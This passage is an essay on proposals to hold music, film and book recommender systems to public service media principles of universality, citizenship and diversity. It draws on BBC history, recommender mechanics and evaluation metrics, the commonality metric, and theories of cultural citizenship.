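# Universality, citizenship and diversity: public service media principles as a standard for recommender systems

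## Public service media, recommender systems and the proposal to connect them

Public service media (PSM) are media organisations that exist to serve the public, are accountable to it and independent of government, and often receive public money. The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) is the best known. Recommender systems select and rank items for the users of services such as Spotify and Netflix. Here the term also covers the catalogue, labels, interface and people that the software depends on. Between 2022 and 2024 Georgina Born, a scholar of music and media, worked with the computer scientists Fernando Diaz and Andres Ferraro and the media researcher Gustavo Ferreira on a proposal that recommenders for music, film and books should meet three principles that developed around public broadcasting. Universality means that a service should be open to all, cover all genres, and serve both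 the whole public and its minorities. Citizenship means that it should address people as members of a society, and not only as customers. Diversity means that it should offer variety in the works and in who makes them.

### The BBC and its relatives

From 1919, manufacturers, educators, unions and public interest groups set up radio stations. By the mid-1920s, according to Raboy's encyclopedia entry *Public Service Media*, stations funded by advertising were well established in the United States, Canada and parts of Europe. In Britain, however, a committee under Sir Frederick Sykes told Parliament in 1923 that broadcasting was too important to the country for the state to let it become an "unrestricted commercial monopoly". The BBC, founded in 1922, received a royal charter in 1927 and remained the country's only broadcaster for about three decades. Its first director-general, John Reith,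 wanted it to reach everyone in the country and to "inform, educate and entertain" them. He also declared that the BBC would give the public what it needs, not what it wants. Raboy thinks this elitism later hurt public service broadcasting, once audiences could switch to commercial channels.

A UNESCO handbook quoted by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK traces the public service model to its founders' doubt that either the market or the state would inform, educate and entertain everybody. Public broadcasters are therefore meant to be independent of government, unlike state broadcasters, which take orders from ministers. The BBC has been funded mainly by a licence fee, a yearly charge on households, so that it does not have to ask the Treasury for a grant. Its independence is incomplete because the government sets the fee, but public broadcasters in other countries have had less. In France, Raboy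 notes, the heads of public broadcasting traditionally changed with every change of government. In the United States, noncommercial stations stayed marginal, and Congress ended their federal funding in July 2025.

Public service media are hard to distinguish clearly from commercial media. Jean-Paul Philippot, then president of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, said, "We are working for citizens, not shareholders" (EBU, 2012). Both the EBU and UNESCO's *Public Service Broadcasting* define public service broadcasting as "made, financed and controlled" by the public, for the public. This definition fits the BBC but not ITV or Channel 5, which count as public service broadcasters in Britain although, according to the London School of Economics' *Public Service Media background*, both are privately owned and commercially funded. Channel 4 is publicly owned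 but commercially funded.

These broadcasters share a set of duties. The regulator, Ofcom, sets quotas for news, regional programmes and original British production, and in return the commercial channels get prominent places in the on-screen programme guide. Sky makes a good deal of news and arts television but has no such duties, so it does not count as a public service broadcaster. According to the history of British television in *A Future for Public Service Television*, edited by Freedman and Goblot (2018), lawmakers have attached public service to whole channels and broadcasters far more than to individual programmes. This is relevant to recommenders because it means that judging a service by its output as a whole is already part of the public service tradition.

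The idea of public service media also changed over time from the universality of Reith's BBC. The Annan report of 1977 argued that television should serve the various groups in British society as well as cater for everyone at once. Channel 4 followed in 1982 and added diversity as a principle alongside universality.

### Four lists of principles

Several bodies have tried to define public service. In the 1980s the British Broadcasting Research Unit asked roughly twenty broadcasters, critics and outsiders for its central principles and published the result. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, lists four principles, which Sørensen (2019) reproduces in *Public Service Media, Diversity and Algorithmic Recommendation*. European broadcasters committed themselves to six values in the EBU's 2012 declaration, *Empowering Society*. Born's chapter in the collection by Freedman and Goblot lists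 four principles, adds diversity as a fifth, and quotes much of the Research Unit's text.

| Principle | Research Unit (1980s) | UNESCO, in Sørensen | EBU (2012) | Born, in Freedman and Goblot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diversity | As provision for minorities | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an addition |
| Independence | As distance from vested interests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
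| Quality | As competition in good programming | – | As "excellence" | Yes |
| Citizenship | – | – | Within universality | Yes |
| Accountability | – | – | Yes | Under funding |
| Innovation | – | – | Yes | Under quality |
| Distinctiveness | – | Yes | – | Under quality |

Universality and diversity appear in every list of public service media principles, though in the 1980s diversity was called minorities. Most other principles appear in only some of the lists. Independence is as constant as universality, but Born and her co-authors leave it out of the principles they select for recommenders. This is understandable, because independence describes how an organisation stands towards governments and owners, which nobody could judge from a list of recommended songs, whereas reach and variety show in what users receive. The omission is still a weakness, because someone has to decide which works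 a recommender should bring to everybody, and it matters who can put pressure on that person.

Of these four lists, only Born's gives citizenship its own heading, but the idea also appears in the EBU declaration, which begins by stating that its members "belong to the citizens we serve" and puts democratic participation under universality. In this literature, citizenship seems to be more the purpose of the other items than a separate item. Born and her colleagues likewise treat universality and diversity as means to a stronger citizenship.

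### How a recommender turns behaviour into a list

A streaming service logs each user's plays, skips, ratings and purchases. From the log, its engineers can build a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and an entry wherever a user has played or rated something. Nearly all of the table is blank, and the recommender estimates the missing entries. In the film data that Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues (2022) used in *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content*, 6,040 users had given about a million ratings to 3,900 films, which fills roughly 4 per cent of the cells.

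There are two common ways to predict what a user will like. Content-based filtering uses labels on the items, so someone who watched three Danish crime series gets a fourth. Collaborative filtering uses other people's behaviour and requires no information about the items themselves. One widespread version, matrix factorisation, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. To calculate a score, it multiplies each of the user's numbers by the item's matching number and adds the results. It adjusts the numbers until these scores are close to the entries already in the table of users and items, then uses the same calculation to predict the missing entries. Suppose a user's numbers are (2, 1) and three unseen films have (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 2). The predicted scores are 2×1 + 1×0 = 2, 2×0 + 1×3 = 3 and 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, so the third film is ranked first.

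After sorting, the service usually applies further rules. It may drop what the user has already seen, or make room for a title that its editors want to promote. The interface then affects how much of the list users notice, and the service adds what they do next to its log. Sørensen, who interviewed staff at European public broadcasters about their recommenders, notes that schedulers would place a worthy programme next to a popular one because they wanted people to see it, whereas collaborative filtering typically involves no such intention.

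Developers score a recommender by a kind of rehearsal. They hide part of each user's record, let the system rank items on the basis of the remainder, and check whether the hidden favourites come out near the top. The film study by Ferraro and colleagues treated a rating of 4 or 5 as a sign that the film was relevant to that user. Three measures are standard:

- Precision is the share of the items at the top of the list that are relevant to the user.
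- Recall is the share of all the user's relevant items that appear at the top of the list.
- NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) adds up the relevance of the listed items, counting each for less the lower it stands, and divides the total by what a perfect ordering would have earned.

If a user has four hidden favourites and a list of five films has favourites in first and fourth place, precision is 2/5 and recall is 2/4. NDCG usually weights an item at rank *i* by 1/log₂(*i*+1), so the two favourites add up to 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. A perfect list would total 2.56, so NDCG is 1.43/2.56 = 0.56. If the second favourite moves up from fourth place to second, NDCG rises to 0.64, but precision and recall do not change.

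On live services, companies also track click-through rates and consumption. Businesses like all these metrics because they correlate with users staying and paying. But developers calculate each metric per user and then average the scores, so the metrics don't measure whether users share an experience. Suppose one service shows a thousand people a different film each, and another shows them all the same film. If everyone likes their film, the two services have identical precision, but only the second service's users could talk to each other about what they saw.

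### The proposal and its scope

Born, Diaz, Ferraro and Ferreira address that blind spot. Born and Diaz had already worked on related questions in a white paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Music Recommendation, and the Curation of Culture* (Born, Morris and colleagues, 2021). It came from a two-day workshop in Paris in October 2019, where scholars and computer scientists met people from the music business. The white paper mostly lists open questions, such as what picture of the listener engineers build into their systems, how algorithms affect the music that artists make, and whose interests a platform optimises for.

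In their 2022 conference paper, Ferraro and colleagues moved from raising questions to proposing a standard. They named universality, citizenship and diversity as the relevant principles and introduced the commonality metric, which measures how far all users together become familiar with categories of content that editors have chosen. They tested it only on films. The longer version, *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, by Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), appeared in a journal in 2024. It added music and literature and covered in much more detail who the editors should be. A 2024 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University extended the argument beyond the metric to the quality of music, the formation of taste and the structure of the industry.

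The longer paper argues that although recommendations reach people one at a time, billions of them together can change what a whole population knows and likes over the years. If so, designers already influence culture, and the open question is what they should use that influence for. Engineers tend to build for what they measure, so a new metric is a practical way to put a different value into the system. A century of thinking about what media owe the public can supply that value.

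Ferraro and colleagues draw on writings about the principles of public broadcasting, but their work "does not aim to be an intervention in PSM"; they want the result to apply to recommender design in general. They have no plan for the BBC's own recommender, and evidence that the BBC falls short of universality would not count against their argument. A public broadcaster has a charter or a licence that obliges it to serve everyone, but Spotify has neither, so Ferraro and colleagues need some other reason why the standard should apply there.

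Both papers open with the premise that recommender systems "have become the dominant means of curating cultural content", which is too strong. It is doubtful for music in Britain. *The impact of recommendation algorithms on the UK's music industry*, a report on the British government's website, found that recommendation algorithms do not guide most listens on streaming services. People search for a song or go back to their own playlists. One could reply that a recommender, on the papers' broad definition, includes the catalogue and the search interface, or that a song someone looks up today may have come from a recommendation last year. Either reply is reasonable, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that recommenders have a large influence.

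Ferraro and colleagues discuss only music, film and literature, which they argue need different norms from news. Much of the debate about recommenders has concerned news, where the worry is that people will miss facts or opposing views. News editors have a fairly clear notion of variety. One practitioner whom Sørensen interviewed, for example, wondered whether a system should make sure that users see videos from different parties before an election. The same approach does not work for songs, which have no opposing sides to balance. Ferraro and colleagues argue that expressive works matter to a democracy through feeling and identity. They rely on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, for whom emotion is part of ethical reasoning, so that people who know the stories and music of many groups become better able to recognise and tolerate one another. A listener who never hears anything from West Africa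 does not miss any facts she needs to vote. Any loss to her as a citizen would be in her acquaintance with other people's lives, which a standard of accuracy or political balance would not measure.

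## Universality: access, range and shared experience

People who say that a service should be "for everyone" can mean several different things. Born and Prosser (2001), in *Culture and Consumerism*, proposed to redefine public service broadcasting around universality, citizenship and quality, at a time when competition rules were putting pressure on the BBC. In her chapter in the collection by Freedman and Goblot, Born sets out three senses that she and Prosser, a legal scholar, give to universality:

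- Technical and geographical universality means that everyone can receive the service wherever they live, ideally without paying at the point of use.
- Universality of genre means that the service offers every kind of programme, from news to comedy.
- Social and cultural universality means that the service helps to create a "common culture" and also caters for the country's minorities.

Social and cultural universality has two aims, which Born calls commonality and plurality. They can conflict because a channel is not addressing everybody during an hour it gives to one minority.

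### Access

The idea of equal access is older than broadcasting. From 1840 the British post carried a letter anywhere in the country for a penny, whereas the price had previously depended on distance. Peter Goodwin gives this history in *Universalism in Public Service Media*, which Ferrell Lowe and Savage (2020) edited with Mercedes Medina. The BBC originally planned eight radio stations, which left large areas where only people with expensive receivers could hear anything. Reith extended the network, which annoyed some manufacturers who had planned to sell those receivers.

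Goodwin, a sceptic, tells this history to show how many exceptions the principle always had. Listeners had to buy a set, which many working-class families could not afford. Hundreds of thousands of people in Britain had such poor reception that cable companies made good money by selling them a better signal. The principle also applied only within a single country. Now that programmes travel over the internet, Goodwin thinks nothing is left of geographical universality, because in theory anyone anywhere can receive anything.

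Universal access is an unfinished aim rather than an obsolete one. Martin and Johnson (2023), in *Universality*, cite an Ofcom survey in which 7 per cent of British households had no internet access at home, rising to 18 per cent among poorer groups and people over 65. Goodwin rightly answers that similar gaps existed in the 1920s, but that doesn't mean the aim has been met or should be dropped. Access also matters for recommenders. Someone without a connection or a subscription leaves no trace in a service's log, so a measure of what its users share, such as the commonality metric, would miss that person. A service could score well while reaching only people who can pay. Born objects to subscription funding for a similar reason: it favours the better off and splits the audience.

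### Mixed programming

For most of the twentieth century, broadcasters offered their range of genres through mixed programming, in which one channel carries many kinds of programme. This gave people with different tastes something to look forward to and was also a way to widen those tastes. Someone who switched on for a dance band might leave the set on and hear a talk about astronomy. Born writes that popular programmes were valuable in themselves and also drew audiences "serendipitously, across different and unforeseen kinds of programming".

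This worked because listeners had few alternatives, and it weakened as soon as the BBC provided some. During the Second World War the BBC added a lighter network, the Forces Programme. After the war it ran three networks: the Home Service for middlebrow listeners, the Light Programme for popular entertainment and the Third Programme for high culture. The historian Andrew Crisell, whom Goodwin quotes, sees this as a change of aim. The three networks together still provided "something for everyone", but the BBC had given up "everything for someone", the idea that any one listener would come across the full range. A person who stayed with the Light Programme would no longer come across programmes they didn't expect.

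A public broadcaster was sorting its audience by taste half a century before recommender systems did. Goodwin concludes that universality was never much of a guide to what broadcasters did. He adds that commercial channels also mixed genres as long as there were only a few channels. Both points are fair as history, but the second supports applying universality to recommenders. If a commercial channel could lead people from one genre to another, the effect depended more on how the channel arranged its programmes than on who owned it. A recommender can place any item in its catalogue next to any other, so its designers could again surprise people with other genres if they wanted to. Born thinks that mixed programming remains central but "needs reinvention in digital conditions".

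Brett Mills, a television scholar whose work Future of TV summarises, argues that citizens can see their own lives reflected and valued only if public service broadcasting covers as many genres as possible. He objects to ranking some genres above others. In his view, a service that offered everyone opera and documentaries but no sitcoms would fail many of the people it reached.

### Universal appeal and commonality

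Martin and Johnson describe universal appeal as the principle that public service media should actively serve all possible audiences, with programmes for both mass and minority tastes. Commonality requires that people share something, and a service can achieve universal appeal or commonality without the other.

Suppose a service has four users and recommends up to two programmes to each. Amira's favourite is a crime serial, Ben's is a football documentary, Carys's is a Welsh-language comedy and Dev's is a film about whales. Each user would rate their favourite 5 and their second favourite 4, and no two users share a second favourite. Amira, Ben and Carys would each rate the whale film 3. The table compares three ways to fill their lists.

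| Recommendations | Users who get their favourite | Total of ratings | Pairs of users with a programme in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite and second favourite for each user | 4 of 4 | 4 × 9 = 36 | 0 of 6 |
| Favourite and whale film; for Dev, whale film and second favourite | 4 of 4 | 3 × 8 + 9 = 33 | 6 of 6 |
| Whale film only | 1 of 4 | 3 × 3 + 5 = 14 | 6 of 6 |

Giving everyone their two favourites achieves universal appeal but no commonality, and showing everyone only the whale film does the opposite. The lists that combine favourites with the whale film achieve both, but lower the total rating by 3 points out of 36, or about 8 per cent. The loss would be larger if the other three users hated whales. A recommender that ranks programmes by each user's predicted rating will always choose the two favourites, because a programme rated 4 ranks above one rated 3.

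The commonality metric sets a looser standard than this example because it counts categories rather than titles. By this measure, two people could have something in common after watching different films of the same kind.

The difference between appeal and commonality also explains a long dispute about what public broadcasters are for. In 1986 a government-appointed committee on the BBC's funding, led by the economist Alan Peacock, treated public service broadcasting as whatever people might collectively want after commercial companies had satisfied them as individual consumers. On this view, a public broadcaster should make the documentaries, religious programmes and children's television that the market neglects, and leave popular drama to others.

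Born rejects this, arguing in the collection by Freedman and Goblot that public service media should counter fragmentation by providing "common and overlapping spaces and channels", which they can only do with entertainment that draws large audiences. If they are reduced to filling gaps, she expects them to become cultural "ghettoes" and decline. She had already linked popularity to the BBC's legitimacy in a lecture reported on the blog snurb.info.

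Born's position depends on commonality, so someone who sees no value in shared experience has little reason to accept it. If universality meant only universal appeal, the Peacock committee would have a good case, because commercial channels could serve most tastes and the public broadcaster could serve the rest. But a broadcaster that makes only what other channels leave out will mostly attract the people they don't serve, so it can't bring the whole public together.

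The two views conflicted in Flanders in 2017, when the public broadcaster VRT proposed a television channel for preschool children, arguing that its online programmes did not reach families in some social groups. Karen Donders and Hilde Van den Bulck, who studied the decision for the collection by Ferrell Lowe and Savage, judged that the channel would have had little effect on the market. The regulator's advice was roughly neutral. After fierce lobbying by commercial broadcasters, the Flemish government refused the proposal, and VRT had to settle for a few hours a day on one of its other channels.

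### The case for sharing, and whose culture it was

The broadcasting historian Paddy Scannell made an influential case for shared experience in a 1989 article. He argued that radio and television made public life more equal by making political, religious and cultural events, as well as entertainment, available to everyone. Few people could attend a coronation or a cup final, but broadcasting let nearly anyone follow one from home.

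Scannell (2006) added in *Broadcasting and Time* that people watching a live broadcast know that countless others are seeing the same thing at the same moment, and can bring it up with any of them the next day. He thought that public opinions and tastes grow out of such common experiences. He contrasted this with the satellite service Sky, which then offered about a thousand channels, an on-screen guide and a recorder with which viewers could build their own schedules. He compared Sky to a supermarket and thought it moved television "from public time into the private times of private individuals". This description fits streaming even better, because Sky viewers still had to put together their own selection.

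The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a political version of the argument in *Republic.com 2.0* (2007). He held that a diverse democracy needs citizens to come across material they would not have chosen, and that most citizens should share a range of experiences. Without these, he thought, people find it harder to see one another as fellow citizens and to deal with problems that affect them all. He also pointed out that some goods are worth more to each person when others enjoy them too.

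That last idea changes the result of the example. Suppose each of the four users gets one extra point from the whale film because the others have seen it too. The lists that include it then total 3 × 9 + 10 = 37 points, more than the 36 for two favourites each, so sharing would no longer lower the total. A recommender that predicts each user's rating separately cannot account for the extra point.

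Both arguments apply less well to music, films and books. Scannell's relies on live broadcasting, which people watch or hear at the same time, whereas two people may hear the same album years apart. They can still talk about it, as readers do with novels, but neither can assume that the other knows it. Sunstein was mainly concerned with politics. His claim that common experiences help a society to solve its problems is plausible for a televised debate but less obvious for a pop song. Whether recommenders fragment audiences is a separate empirical question.

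Another objection is that the old common audience was partly a fiction. The BBC's first organiser of programmes, C. A. Lewis, wrote in 1924 that he aimed to cater for the majority 75 per cent of the time and to set aside the rest for "certain important minorities". Goodwin asks who these minorities were and what made them important. Sørensen (2020) similarly argues in *Personalised Universalism in the Age of Algorithms* that an elite decided what was suitable for the masses, and that those who embraced the idea of a national culture did so in largely mythical terms. Even when public broadcasters had a monopoly, he writes, not all opinions got a hearing. Shared experience could then simply mean that everyone heard what one class in one country thought good. The cultural theorist Stuart Hall, whom Born quotes, likewise wanted broadcasters to re-imagine the nation without reimposing a unity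 that had never existed.

The objection is right about the past, but it is more a criticism of what people shared than of sharing itself. In the example, the recommender could show all four users Carys's Welsh comedy, with subtitles, instead of the film about whales. Born wants something like this, because she thinks a common culture includes works through which minorities speak to everyone else. This makes it very important which works are chosen and who chooses them.

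The principle also leaves open who counts as "everyone". Sørensen points out that public broadcasters still work within a nation while media companies have become global. A streaming service could aim at commonality within Wales, within Britain or among all its users worldwide. These aims may well conflict, because a song that every Welsh listener knows adds almost nothing to what listeners share across the world. A national broadcaster's charter settles which population it serves, but a global platform would have to decide for itself.

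### Can personalisation be universal?

Some scholars think that personalisation could achieve universality. Public broadcasters were already trying to combine the two when Van den Bulck and Moe compared their strategies in *Public service media, universality and personalisation through algorithms* (2018). Sørensen gives the idea a theoretical basis by arguing that universality can also mean each citizen's access to a wide range of material. Personalisation would be out of place in public service media if universality meant that every citizen receives the same information, he argues, but it never worked that way in practice.

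Sørensen classifies the purposes of public service media by how they are justified and whom they address. They can be justified as competing in or compensating for a market, or as serving society's interest in cohesion, and they can address the audience as a whole or individual users. The early monopoly broadcasters served cohesion and addressed everyone together. Sørensen thought most public broadcasters in 2020 were competing in a market and had begun to address individuals. He calls serving cohesion by addressing people individually "personalised enlightenment", and in 2020 he knew of no obvious examples. Such a service would fit educational and enlightening material to each person's needs while also attending to the interests that citizens share. Sørensen admits that it could become an updated form of paternalism.

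Lizzie Jackson, in the collection by Ferrell Lowe and Savage, is more optimistic. She expects public service media to appeal to more people because software can repackage the same material for a mass audience, a group or a single person. Her evidence includes a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation newsroom in Hamilton, near Toronto, that began to publish for mobile phones first. The change was highly disruptive, but the local audience grew substantially and more young people used the service. This result is encouraging for reach but offers little evidence about personalisation, since a newsroom can publish the same stories to every phone.

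Personalisation can plausibly improve access, for instance by supplying the right language, and it can certainly improve appeal. It can also bring back "everything for someone" if the system varies each user's recommendations. But none of this gives users a shared experience. A personalised enlightenment service might give Amira a documentary about policing and Ben one about the economics of sport. Both would learn something, but they would still have no shared experience. Sørensen answers that all citizens should be able to become equally well informed about matters of mutual importance. That works for news, because people can learn about the same election from different programmes. Songs and novels have no such common subject, so people who share a culture have to know some of the same works, or at least the same kinds of work.

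Even so, personalisation and commonality are compatible, because commonality depends on what a population ends up knowing, and a system can get people there by different routes. It could recommend the whale film to Ben after a documentary about ocean swimming and to Amira after a thriller set at sea. Scannell's complaint about Sky applies only when both the route and the programmes it leads to are private to each viewer.

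### How British policy is changing the term

British policymakers have been redefining universality for television. Martin and Johnson compared the laws and licences that govern the BBC, ITV and Channel 4 with the broadcasters' annual reports and with policy documents published up to 2023. They found that the law was fairly clear about access. The BBC's charter required it to do everything "reasonably practicable" to make its services available to their intended audiences. But the law was written for broadcast signals, and the public service duties of ITV and Channel 4 did not yet cover their on-demand services.

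The law was much vaguer about appeal. Under its charter, the BBC was to serve diverse audiences but also to be "distinctive", which meant substantially different from comparable providers. Martin and Johnson conclude that the BBC had to appeal to a wide audience, but not too wide. In their annual reports for 2021/22, the broadcasters adapted the idea to their own situations. The BBC stressed distinctiveness, ITV the size of its audience, and Channel 4 the representation of diverse communities.

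In the policy debates, even access became negotiable. Ofcom found that the BBC's iPlayer reached 28 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 in a week, against 66 per cent for Netflix, and suggested that the existing broadcasters might never connect with all audiences. It proposed bringing in new providers without requiring their programmes to be free. The government's 2022 white paper did not mention universality, and neither did the 2023 draft Media Bill. The draft bill also reduced the range of genres that public service broadcasters had to offer, but extended the duties of the commercial ones to their on-demand services. Parliament passed a later version as the Media Act 2024. A House of Lords committee kept the word "universality" in 2022 but wrote that it "does not necessarily mean delivering everything for everyone across every platform". Martin and Johnson point out that on this definition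 the BBC could charge extra for popular drama and still call itself universal.

They think that policymakers have responded wrongly to young people leaving for YouTube and TikTok. Ministers and regulators are asking less of public broadcasters, when they could instead change the terms on which those platforms carry public service programmes. At present, the broadcasters get too little advertising revenue and data in return and have no control over what appears around their work. The criticism is persuasive on access and appeal, because a programme on YouTube reaches its viewers partly through YouTube's recommender, and YouTube has no obligation to the public broadcaster.

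Commonality has almost disappeared from this debate. In a 2022 speech, Tim Davie, then the BBC's director-general, divided universality into access for everyone, relevance to all audiences and engagement by the vast majority of them. A service could achieve all three without any two people watching the same programme. The BBC and ITV still promise "shared national moments" in their annual reports, but they associate these with live broadcasts, which are very rare in a catalogue of songs, films or novels.

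## Citizenship: from the informed voter to cultural citizenship

A service can reach everyone and still treat them only as customers. Born, in her chapter in Freedman and Goblot's collection, regards this as typical of commercial media. Amira wants a good crime serial as a consumer, but as a citizen she may also want Welsh-language children's programmes to exist even though she will never watch one, and she has a stake in what her neighbours believe about the police. Miller (2001), in *Introducing … Cultural Citizenship*, points out that governments expect both attitudes from the same person. A log of plays and skips records what people want as consumers far better than what they want as citizens.

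In 1960 the British government asked a committee under the industrialist Sir Harry Pilkington to advise on the future of broadcasting. Its 1962 report, which Julian Petley revisits in the same collection, rejected the idea that broadcasters should simply give the public what it wants. Petley quotes the committee's view that this idea is "patronising and arrogant" because it reduces the public to a mass audience with average tastes. People share some interests with nearly everyone and others with very few, so a service that caters only for majorities cannot fully satisfy anyone. Rupert Murdoch took the opposite view in 1989, complaining that British television had always assumed people could not be trusted to watch what they wanted.

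A good recommender answers much of Pilkington's complaint about mass television, because it can find each person's unusual interests as well as their popular ones. But the committee also had aims beyond satisfying wants that people already have. It wanted television to show experiences "which some have explored here and there but few everywhere", and to give dissent a hearing so that society could judge it.

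The traditional account of citizenship as a purpose of public service media focused on informed voters. Born uses the term "cultural citizenship" for a wider idea that includes drama, comedy, sport and the arts as well as news. Other scholars had already developed the idea as an addition to an older list of citizens' rights.

### Marshall's three kinds of rights and a proposed fourth

The older list comes from the sociologist T. H. Marshall, who lectured on citizenship in Cambridge in 1949. Marshall (1950), in *Citizenship and Social Class and other essays*, divided it into three elements:

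- Civil rights protect individual freedom. They include freedom of speech and faith, the right to own property, and the right to justice, which the courts uphold.
- Political rights allow people to vote and hold office, through parliament and local councils.
- Social rights run from "a modicum of economic welfare and security" to a full share in the "social heritage" and a civilised life by the standards of the society. Schools and social services provide them.

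Culture is already part of T. H. Marshall's "social heritage". He developed the idea from an 1873 paper by the economist Alfred Marshall, who hoped that every man could one day live like a gentleman. The economist favoured free markets but thought the state had to compel children to attend school, because uneducated people cannot appreciate the good things in life and so cannot freely choose them. This is a problem for anyone who wants consumers' preferences to decide everything, because those preferences depend partly on what people have had a chance to learn. A recommender trained on past plays starts from preferences already shaped by those unequal chances.

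Marshall wrote about a single national heritage. De Jong (2013) notes in *Cultural Citizenship* that Marshall considered only England and took a family with a male breadwinner as his basic unit. As migration made European societies more diverse, scholars began to ask whose heritage citizens were supposed to share, and several proposed adding cultural citizenship to Marshall's three kinds of citizenship.

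The anthropologist Renato Rosaldo defined cultural citizenship in 1994 as "the right to be different" from the dominant national community in race, ethnicity or native language, without losing the right to belong and to take part in democracy. *Cultural Citizenship as Subject-Making* (Ong, 1996) quotes the definition in full. Rosaldo called the term a "deliberate oxymoron", since citizenship suggests sameness and culture suggests difference. He studied Latinos in San Jose, California, some of whom were born in the United States but were often taken for foreigners. Stanford News reported that one woman told the researchers she had been "participating in rituals of my own exclusion" in a church group.

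The sociologist Jan Pakulski (1997) put more weight on how a society portrays its members. He included rights to be visible in its public symbols, to be represented with dignity, and to maintain a distinct identity and pass it on. *Cultural Citizenship* (Miller, 2011) defines cultural citizenship more broadly as "the right to know and speak", alongside a political right to reside and vote and an economic right to work and prosper. This definition includes access to the means of communication.

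These definitions imply different requirements for a music service. Rosaldo's definition concerns political standing, which no playlist can provide. Under Pakulski's, a service would fail Somali listeners if it carried no Somali music or presented it in a demeaning way. Miller's would also require that Somali musicians be able to get their recordings onto the service.

Ong objects that Rosaldo describes only one side of an unequal relationship. Minorities can claim a place, but officials, employers and neighbours also decide who belongs. In her study of Asian immigrants to the United States, she argues that these groups judge newcomers by race, wealth and self-reliance together. She therefore calls cultural citizenship a process of "self-making and being-made". Something similar happens when a streaming service classifies a singer as "world music" before listeners have heard her.

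None of these definitions clearly requires people outside a minority to listen to it, although Miller came close in 2001 by asking the mainstream to acknowledge difference. Born goes further and wants a common culture that includes works in which minorities speak to everyone else. She calls this intercultural communication, as distinct from intracultural communication within a minority. To defend it, she needs to argue that it matters what the majority hears.

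### Why art and entertainment might matter to democracy

Several writers supply parts of that argument, though none of them makes all of it. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens have to judge what they owe to people unlike themselves, and they need emotion as well as reason to judge well.
2. Social groups have different experiences and unequal chances, which citizens will overlook if they think of everyone only as an individual.
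3. Music, film and fiction can convey what life is like in a group in ways that factual reports cannot.
4. People who encounter the culture of other groups come to understand and tolerate those groups better.
5. Works that address many people together turn strangers into a public that can respond to them.
6. A democracy therefore has a reason to care which works its citizens encounter, and whether they encounter them together.

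The claim about emotion comes from Nussbaum's *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), where she argues that emotions contain judgements about what matters. Feeling compassion involves judging that another person's suffering is serious, that it is undeserved, and that the person's welfare is among one's own concerns. A novel can influence all three judgements, but especially the last, because a reader who has followed a stranger's life for three hundred pages usually cares how it turns out.

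The political philosopher Iris Marion Young reached a similar conclusion in her work on public debate. According to Oxford University Press' *Key Thinker*, she criticised Jürgen Habermas, the best-known theorist of the public sphere, for concentrating on impartial reason and neglecting emotion and storytelling. She thought this excluded people whom others had never regarded as rational.

Young also thought that treating everybody as a unique individual, though it sounds generous, left disadvantaged groups unable to point out what their members had in common. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, she argues that claims made from a group's particular position often help democratic communication when it aims at justice. Lima e Silva and Gonçalves Silva (2019) think that the philosopher Nancy Fraser misread Young's 1990 book as a turn away from economics towards culture, but that Fraser's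 criticisms still exposed tensions in the book.

One danger is that others will assign people to groups those people do not care about. In a 2001 essay, Miller asks whether a culture allows its members to say "Please don't include me". A recommender that infers a listener's ethnicity and sends her music to match may be denying her that choice. She might be of Punjabi descent and like only country music. Young's argument supports making Punjabi music easy for everyone to find, which the service can do without guessing who is Punjabi.

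In a 1993 essay, Hall argued that broadcasting should be the "theatre" in which Britain produces and displays its cultural diversity, and the "forum" in which people negotiate the terms of their life together. He also argued that the quality of life of ethnic minorities depends on the whole society knowing more about black experience, and that people learn about it most vividly from music, film and poetry.

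A recommender could more easily be a theatre than a forum, because it can show people works but usually gives them no place to respond. A forum would not necessarily be friendly, either. Hall later sat on a commission on multi-ethnic Britain, whose report in 2000 led the Conservative leader William Hague to complain of an "assault on British culture and history". Born seems to accept this kind of conflict. The blog post *Institutional Designs for Digitising Democracy* reports a lecture in which she cited the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's warning against making final reconciliation the goal, since that would replace pluralism with a new unified culture.

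### Knowing that others are listening

The idea that works create publics comes from the literary scholar Michael Warner. His *Publics and Counterpublics* (2002) distinguishes a public from the whole people of a country and from a crowd in one place. A public in his sense exists because something addresses it. Unlike a letter, which has a known recipient, a novel is for whoever picks it up, so its public consists of strangers. To belong to it, "merely paying attention can be enough", and no state or other institution can create a public by listing its members.

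Warner adds that a public is reflexive, meaning its members have to imagine themselves as part of it, much as Scannell thought the viewers of a live broadcast did. Without this awareness, a million people could hear the same song without forming a public.

Personalised lists make such awareness difficult. A song is meant for an audience of strangers, but the service labels the playlist as made for one listener. If the service put the same song on two million lists, those listeners would have no way of knowing that they shared it. So common exposure can be high where no public exists, and the commonality metric cannot capture this difference. A service could reduce the problem with little effort by marking the tracks it recommends widely.

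Eric Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, tested whether this awareness matters. In an indigenous community in Mexico, he arranged for some people to hear a radio soap opera against domestic violence privately, and for others to hear it in ways that made it obvious their neighbours were hearing it too. He found no evidence that private listening changed attitudes. Shared listening increased the rejection of violence against women, though it also made people more pessimistic about whether the violence would decline. The study covered only one community, and the programme was not about another ethnic group, but the results suggest that sharing a programme can have an effect of its own.

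Creating a sense of membership from above is harder. De Jong describes how European governments adopted a flag, an anthem and a Europe Day, and how the European Union set aside 215 million euros for a programme from 2007 to 2013 that included town twinning and remembrance projects. In opinion polls, people still identified far more with their nation or region than with Europe. Editors who want a common culture can put works in front of people, but a public forms only if people take up those works.

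### Does other people's culture change attitudes?

The weakest premise is that encountering another group's culture helps people understand that group better. Researchers have tested this with fiction, television and music. They often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. If fiction raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations, a randomly chosen reader would outscore a randomly chosen non-reader about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if fiction had no effect.

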